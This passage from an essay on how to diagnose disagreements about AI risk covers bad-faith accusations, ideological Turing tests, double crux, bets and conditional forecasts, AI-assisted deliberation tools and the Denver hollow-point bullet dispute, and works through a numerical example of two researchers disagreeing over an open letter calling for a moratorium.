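The same check works for AI. A critic who says that every warning about extinction should mention biased software can consider whether every report on biased software should mention extinction. If not, the critic needs a reason for the difference, such as the stronger evidence for present harms. Bensinger and MacAskill had a similar dispute over whether a hostile review of the book should say prominently how worried the reviewer was.

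One critic of Davis replied that people also use language to motivate others, and that opponents can quote a remark out of context. A speaker may therefore have to consider effects that the words don't imply. This is a fair limit on Davis's account. That account explains why the same person demands context in one argument and ignores it in another, but Ngo's account is more useful for predicting how a newspaper will report a speech.

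### Charges of bad faith

Listeners sometimes conclude that a speaker's stated reasons are not the real ones. Matthew Barnett, one of the Mechanize founders who criticised the book, gave the invented example of someone who says that OpenAI is selfishly gambling with everyone's lives so that its staff can live forever. Barnett suspects that many people who talk like this actually object because they care more about future generations than about people alive today, and think OpenAI is endangering the future to benefit the present.

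He prefers the second statement because it reveals a crux of the disagreement. He argues that delaying AI also gambles with lives if AI could have cured the diseases that people die of in the meantime. Selfishness doesn't settle the matter either, because selfish people often build things that benefit others. The accusation therefore disguises a disagreement about values as a claim about motives.

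Barnett's translation fits only some speakers. A person who thinks AI has a 30% chance of killing everyone within twenty years can oppose OpenAI solely for the sake of people alive today. That person disagrees with Barnett about the size of the danger, and Barnett would misrepresent them by attributing the dispute to concern for future generations. They may also sincerely believe that OpenAI's leaders are selfish, although that wouldn't show that the company's work is dangerous.

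Barnett also objects when people who fear extinction bring up job losses, which they wouldn't usually hold against a new technology. Like Soares in his complaint about bioweapons, Barnett wants people to state their real reasons, although Soares wants AI development to stop and Barnett wants the benefits of AI to arrive sooner. But one reply to Barnett pointed out that AI might automate an unusually wide range of work at once. Someone who accepted earlier technologies could therefore consistently worry about this one, so raising job losses as a second concern isn't evidence of deception.

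Better evidence would be someone giving different answers to the same question in public and in private. For example, an executive might tell reporters that the chance of catastrophe is 20% and privately tell investors in the same month that it is negligible. An anonymous survey could show that a company's staff are much less worried than its public statements imply, but it wouldn't identify who was exaggerating. A difference between statements made years apart proves little, because people change their minds.

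Actions that require a sacrifice can also reveal belief. A commenter on Ngo's post described a startup founder who mortgages their parents' house to fund the business. Investors find this convincing because the founder can't easily undo the mortgage and the lender can confirm it. Another commenter thought that an AI company made a similar sacrifice when it warned about its own product, but added that some people dismiss such warnings as marketing. If a warning attracts customers, the company sacrifices little by giving it, so the warning reveals less about what the company believes.

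The absence of a sacrifice is much harder to interpret. An engineer who stays at an AI company may be as frightened as she says but believe the company would replace her within a week if she resigned.

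## Ways of arguing that reveal the kind of disagreement

Two people who want to know why they disagree can ask each other instead of guessing from public statements, and several procedures can help them. They have located the disagreement when both can say what divides them, even if neither has changed their mind. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk mostly located disagreements rather than ending them. The forecasts barely converged, but the organisers could identify many of the expectations behind them.

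### Restating the other side's view

The philosopher Daniel Dennett advised critics to restate an opponent's position so well that the opponent thanks them. A stricter version is the "ideological Turing test", in which someone argues for a view they reject and tries to pass for a person who holds it.

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, measured how often people can give reasons for an opposing view that its supporters agree with. They asked 600 people for three reasons that supported their own view of veganism, Covid-19 vaccines or Brexit, and three that an opponent might give. Other participants rated the reasons without knowing who had written them. A reason written by an opponent passed if the view's real supporters agreed with it at least as much as they typically agreed with reasons from their own side. About 54% passed on vaccines, 65% on Brexit and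 71% on veganism.

So attempts to give even a single reason failed between 29% and 46% of the time, and a person's view of AI risk rests on many reasons. Participants who said they often read about the topic or discussed it with opponents were no more likely to pass. Bensinger's misreading of MacAskill suggests that long experience of the AI debate may not help much either.

Non-vegans agreed with only 32% of the reasons that vegans wrote on their behalf, but they agreed with only slightly more of the reasons that other non-vegans wrote. Similarly, a sceptic who rejects a campaigner's summary of scepticism may be rejecting something that many other sceptics believe. Only the person whose view is being restated can confirm that the restatement is accurate.

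One side can also misunderstand the other more than it is misunderstood. Econlib recounts a 1972 study in which hawks and doves wrote statements of their own views and of each other's. Hawks rejected 16 of the 40 hawkish statements written by doves as too extreme, compared with 11 of 40 written by fellow hawks. Doves rejected 9 of the 40 dovish statements written by hawks and 8 of 40 written by other doves, so only the doves clearly exaggerated the other side's views.

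Restating an opposing view can also change a person's own. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, had 203 people argue either for their own side or for the opposite one. Arguing the opposite side reduced animosity and shifted people's own stance on the issue. This helps if the aim is to end a dispute, but it makes it harder to tell what kind of disagreement they started with, so people should write down their views before they start.

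Listening well has more limited effects. In the experiment reported in *Listen for a change?*, trained canvassers held ten-minute video calls about unauthorised immigration with 1,485 Americans. Attentive, non-judgemental listening improved people's opinion of the canvasser, but the canvassers' story about an undocumented immigrant changed attitudes just as much without this kind of listening.

### Looking for a question that would change both minds

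A double crux is a question on which two people disagree and whose answer could change either person's mind about their main dispute. The technique comes from the Center for Applied Rationality, an American organisation that runs workshops on reasoning. Sabien describes the steps in *Double Crux*. The two people define their terms, replace the general dispute with a specific case, and list what would change their minds. They compare lists, choose a question that appears on both, and imagine each possible answer to check that the answer would change their minds. If it wouldn't, they look for another question.

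For Sabien, two people who disagree about school uniforms have succeeded once they agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying, and shouldn't otherwise. They may still disagree about whether uniforms prevent bullying, but they now know what to investigate.

The evidence for double crux is informal, and Sabien says it has "yet to receive formal study". The method also assumes that two moral, intelligent people who disagree must have different underlying beliefs. Stevenson considered this assumption a useful working rule, but unproven. Two people who treat it as fact may keep looking for a factual crux when they disagree about values.

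A double crux may also not exist, and the two groups in the forecasting study shared few good ones. Even when one exists, the people arguing may know too little to find it. A commenter on the technique described people arguing about a subject they hadn't studied, much as people without medical training might argue about whether a surgeon is cutting correctly. They searched their own beliefs for a crux when they should have read a textbook. Two machine-learning researchers arguing about whether inspectors could enforce a treaty are in the same position.

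### Joint studies, bets and conditional forecasts

In an adversarial collaboration, the parties design a study together and agree beforehand what each result would mean. This makes it harder for the loser to explain the result away, but it takes a lot of time, and often nobody clearly changes their mind.

Proposing a bet is a quick way to test whether people believe the probabilities they give. Suppose a campaigner gives a 40% chance that an evaluator will report some dangerous AI ability by 2030, and a sceptic gives 5%. Someone proposes a bet in which the sceptic pays the campaigner £80 if it happens and the campaigner pays the sceptic £20 if it doesn't. By their own estimates, the campaigner should expect to gain £20 on average (0.4 × 80 − 0.6 × 20) and the sceptic £15 (0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 80). If either refuses, the number they gave may not be what they believe, although some people dislike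 gambling or can't afford to lose.

Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out. The sceptic could pay now and be repaid with interest if everyone survives, but that is a loan, and the borrower may only need cash. People therefore have to bet on earlier events, which may not bear on the main dispute. For example, the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis could have settled a bet, but the median sceptic in the forecasting study had expected to learn nothing about catastrophe from such a proof.

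Conditional forecasts, like those in the forecasting study, deal with this by having people state in advance how much an event would change their estimate of the danger. If someone predicts a large shift but their estimate doesn't change after it happens, both people learn that the event wasn't a crux.

Bets can be conditional too. Two people could bet on whether inspectors would find a secret training run within two years of an international halt, and cancel the bet if there is no halt. The odds they accept reveal how feasible they think it is to enforce a halt, even if they disagree completely about the danger. But if governments never agree to a halt, nobody will find out who was right.

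### Deliberation with help from language models

The best-tested AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts a set of possible group statements, for example 32, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system picks a winner by combining the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election. People then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

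*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports the main experiments, which had 5,734 participants. People preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. The preference was modest, at just over 56% according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026).

This is some of the best evidence that a procedure can reduce disagreement, but the Habermas Machine may be poor at showing where people disagree. It is designed to produce a statement that everyone will endorse. On AI, it might produce "governments should be ready to slow development if the risks become serious". A campaigner who thinks the risks are already serious could endorse that, and so could a sceptic who thinks they never will be. Chalmers warned about this kind of merely verbal agreement.

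*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports a related objection by Volpe, who argues that aiming for consensus may conflict with genuine deliberation. On Volpe's reading, Habermas did not think people should direct a discussion towards consensus.

Pol.is, an older online tool, is better suited than the Habermas Machine to diagnosing a disagreement. People submit short statements and vote on each other's, and the software groups people who vote alike. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts this mapping of disagreement with the Habermas Machine's search for a single statement. A map of votes on AI policy could show that people who agree about the danger split over a moratorium. But as Tessler and colleagues point out, voting on separate statements may miss the reasoning behind people's positions, so someone would still have to ask each group for its reasons.

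### The Denver police bullets

A dispute in Denver shows how separating facts from values can settle a policy question even if people still disagree about the values. In 1974, the police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets, which they said too often left a wounded person able to fire back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet that flattens on impact. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that it would cause far worse injuries. There were public hearings, and both sides turned to ballistics experts for support.

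*The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) recounts how Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman intervened in a dispute over bullets. They noticed that everyone was arguing for or against particular bullets, so officials were acting as amateur ballistics experts and the experts were making policy. Hammond and Adelman separated the two jobs. Policymakers named three things that mattered: the chance that someone hit in the torso couldn't return fire, the chance of serious injury, and the chance of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each.

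The ratings showed that a bullet could be more effective without being more harmful, which both sides had assumed was impossible. Stopping someone depended mostly on the width of the entry wound, while serious injury and harm to bystanders depended mostly on how far the bullet penetrated. The policymakers couldn't agree how much weight each goal deserved, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights. The bullet that scored highest was better than the old one on all three goals, and less likely to cause injury than the one the police chief had recommended. The city council and all the other parties accepted it.

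Invented scores, where higher is better, show why the quarrel over weights didn't matter.

| Bullet | Stopping power | Avoiding serious injury | Bystander safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old round-nosed | 30 | 50 | 50 | 43 |
| Hollow-point | 80 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Alternative | 70 | 60 | 60 | 63 |

If the other two goals share the remaining weight equally, the hollow-point bullet scores higher than the alternative only when stopping power gets more than about 71% of the weight. A police officer and a civil liberties lawyer could therefore have very different priorities and still both choose the alternative. Hammond and Adelman settled the dispute over the bullet even though the disagreement over values remained.

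The same procedure is much harder to apply to AI risk. Ballistics experts can fire bullets into test material, but nobody can repeatedly test whether a superintelligence would escape control. Well-informed people estimate the danger so differently that there is no single set of ratings to combine with the public's priorities. People also disagree about who counts as an expert. Experts have to decide how much evidence is enough to call a danger real, which depends partly on whether they think a false alarm or a missed warning would be worse.

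Hammond, Harvey and Hastie (1992) argue in *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge* that policymakers often fail to use science well because they overlook existing methods for handling uncertain scientific judgements. One simple approach to AI would be to rate each policy under both the sceptics' forecasts and the concerned group's, and look for policies that do well under both. The joint list by the "AI 2027" forecasters and their critics is roughly the result of such a search. A moratorium isn't on that list, so people arguing about one still have to find out where they differ.

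### Two researchers and a letter

Suppose Nadia wants to sign an open letter and her colleague Owen refuses. The letter says that AI poses a serious risk of human extinction and that governments should impose a moratorium. Nadia and Owen could work through the following questions in order.

| Step | Question | Answer that identifies the disagreement | What it would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | What do the letter's main terms mean? | Once the terms are clear, they make the same choice | Verbal |
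| Restatement | Can each give the other's reasons? | The objection disappears after a correction | A misunderstanding |
| Probabilities | How likely is extinction without a halt? | The numbers differ widely | Factual, but perhaps irrelevant to the letter |
| Counterfactual | Would you switch if you held the other's number? | Yes | Factual, with the danger as a crux |
| Feasibility | How likely is a halt that holds? | The numbers differ, and swapping them changes a decision | Strategic, based on a feasibility belief |
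| Values | How much less risk would justify the delay? | The answers differ, though they predict the same consequences | Value |
| Audience | Would you sign the same demand with a different opening? | Yes | Rhetorical |

Nadia and Owen first compare what they mean by "serious risk". Sabien retells the story of Sherman Kent, a CIA official who found that analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report but meant anything from 20% to 80%. Nadia and Owen both turn out to consider a 5% risk of extinction serious. Owen had assumed that the moratorium would be permanent, but the organisers mean five years. He still refuses after learning this, so the dispute isn't only about words.

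Nadia then tries to restate Owen's view and says he considers extinction science fiction. Owen replies that he is worried, but he expects the campaign to fail and thinks a halt would lead to deaths by delaying new medicines. He says Nadia has forgotten those patients. She replies that she accepts the delay because the danger is worse. Each tries again until the other is satisfied with the restatement, but they still disagree about the letter.

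Nadia and Owen write down their probabilities separately, so that neither influences the other. Nadia puts the risk of extinction without a halt at 20%, and Owen puts it at 8%. Both think a five-year halt would remove four-fifths of the risk, which is 16 percentage points for her and 6.4 for him. Nadia says she would still sign at 8%, and Owen says he would still refuse at 20%, so their factual disagreement about the danger doesn't by itself explain their choices.

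Nadia gives the campaign a 20% chance of producing a lasting halt, and Owen gives it 2%. She would withdraw her support if she came to believe his figure, but she is surprised to learn that he would still refuse to support the campaign if he believed hers.

To compare their values, Nadia and Owen first check that they expect the same number of patients to die because of the delay. Then each says how large a cut in the risk of extinction would justify those deaths if the halt were certain to happen. Nadia says 1 percentage point and Owen says 5. Since they predict the same consequences, this is a disagreement about values.

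Finally, Owen dislikes the opening sentence because he thinks officials will stop reading at the word "extinction". But he wouldn't sign a version that opened with cyberattacks either, so his disagreement with Nadia about rhetoric isn't why he refuses to sign.

The other differences combine in the campaign's expected gain, which is the chance of success multiplied by the amount by which the risk removed exceeds the reduction needed to justify the delay. Unlike the earlier decision model, this calculation counts the harm of delay only if a halt happens. Nadia's expected gain is 0.2 × (16 − 1) = 3 points. Suppose both think the campaign is worth the time and effort if the expected gain is more than half a point.

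| Numbers Owen takes from Nadia | Expected gain in points | Would he sign? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | No |
| Danger | 0.22 | No |
| Chance of success | 0.28 | No |
| Weight given to the delay | 0.11 | No |
| Danger and weight | 0.30 | No |
| Chance of success and danger | 2.20 | Yes |
| Chance of success and weight | 1.08 | Yes |

To sign, Owen would have to become more hopeful about the campaign and also change his mind about either the danger or the delay. His refusal is therefore strategic, factual and evaluative at once. Evidence about past treaties could persuade Nadia to withdraw but couldn't, on its own, persuade Owen to sign. They now know where they disagree, and although they still disagree, they might both sign a different letter, such as one asking governments to develop ways of verifying a halt, which wouldn't delay any medicines.

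### How the procedures fail

The numbers in this example look more precise than real beliefs are. Nadia's decision changes when the chance of success falls below about 3%. If she thinks it could be anywhere from 2% to 30%, her calculation doesn't firmly support signing. People should give ranges and check whether their decision is the same at both ends. They should also allow time for thought, since participants in the forecasting study gave very different answers to similar questions after short and long consideration.

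People can also invent cruxes on the spot. Someone who has opposed regulation for years may never have asked themselves what would change their mind, but will name something to be polite when a partner asks. Sabien notes that people who are trying to win may bury their real crux in a long list of supporting points. Others discover only after the evidence comes in that they had further reasons. One safeguard is to ask the same question a week later without showing people their earlier answer. Another is to ask what they would do tomorrow if the evidence on their crux went against them.

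Most of these procedures favour people who are comfortable with probabilities. A community organiser may know a lot about how police use faulty software without being able to put a percentage on anything. When a conversation relies on percentages, a forecaster will seem better informed, whether or not that is true. The organiser could instead rank dangers, choose between policies, or say which of two outcomes would be worse. A commenter on double crux raised a related problem. People may reasonably trust a cultural consensus that nobody has ever justified explicitly, and they would have little to say when asked for their crux.

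Some motives never come up. Owen may be afraid of losing his job if his name appears on the letter, or of disappointing friends, and questions about treaties or patients wouldn't reveal that. Nadia could ask whether he would support the letter in an anonymous ballot. If he would, something about signing in public is stopping him, and he can say so without explaining what it is.

### Whether to discuss motives

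In *Assume Bad Faith*, Davis defines bad faith as having real reasons that differ from one's apparent ones, and thinks this is normal. He imagines a factory owner who wants to build on a wetland and an environmentalist who wants to stop him. The regulator may consider only harm to birds, so the two argue about whether a gas from the factory upsets birds. Neither cares much about the answer, and public knowledge about the gas suffers. An argument about the paperwork that an AI safety law would create can work the same way if the parties' real disagreement is about whether AI is dangerous enough to need a law.

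Davis thinks people can either discuss only the arguments and treat everyone's motives as off-topic, or question each other's motives openly, which he calls "full-contact psychoanalysis". Open questioning can turn a false dispute about facts into an honest negotiation over interests, but few people do it well. He recommends keeping to the arguments by default and raising motives only when someone keeps evading the point. Even then, a critic should suggest a specific motive, which the other person can answer, rather than make a general accusation of bad faith.

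He also claims that honest disagreements rarely last. A commenter objected that people who start from different priors can keep disagreeing honestly, and the forecasting study supports this objection.

People also judge motives badly, which is a practical reason to set them aside. Morgan (2025), in *We shouldn’t assume bad intent from those we disagree with*, describes research on "motive attribution asymmetry", the tendency to attribute to rivals the opposite of the emotions that drive oneself. For example, a campaigner who acts out of concern for humanity may too readily conclude that an AI company's staff act out of contempt for humanity.

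Sabien defends assuming good faith with an analogy. If 70% of the marbles in a bag are black, the best guess for every marble is black, even though 30% of the guesses will be wrong. Likewise, if most people are honest, assuming honesty every time produces the fewest mistakes. But that is the best policy only if all mistakes are equally bad. If 70% of speakers are honest and trusting a dishonest one does three times as much harm as doubting an honest one, then trusting everyone does more harm than doubting everyone (0.3 × 3 = 0.9, against 0.7). Assuming good faith is usually reasonable for a friend in a private conversation, but it may be too risky for a regulator who relies on a company's safety claims.

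Motives also matter more when the listener can't check the argument independently. If Owen bases his case on the history of arms treaties, Nadia can read that history herself, and his reasons for mentioning it are irrelevant. But if he works for an AI company and cites its unpublished safety tests, she has to decide how far to trust him, so it is fair to ask what he would lose by signing.
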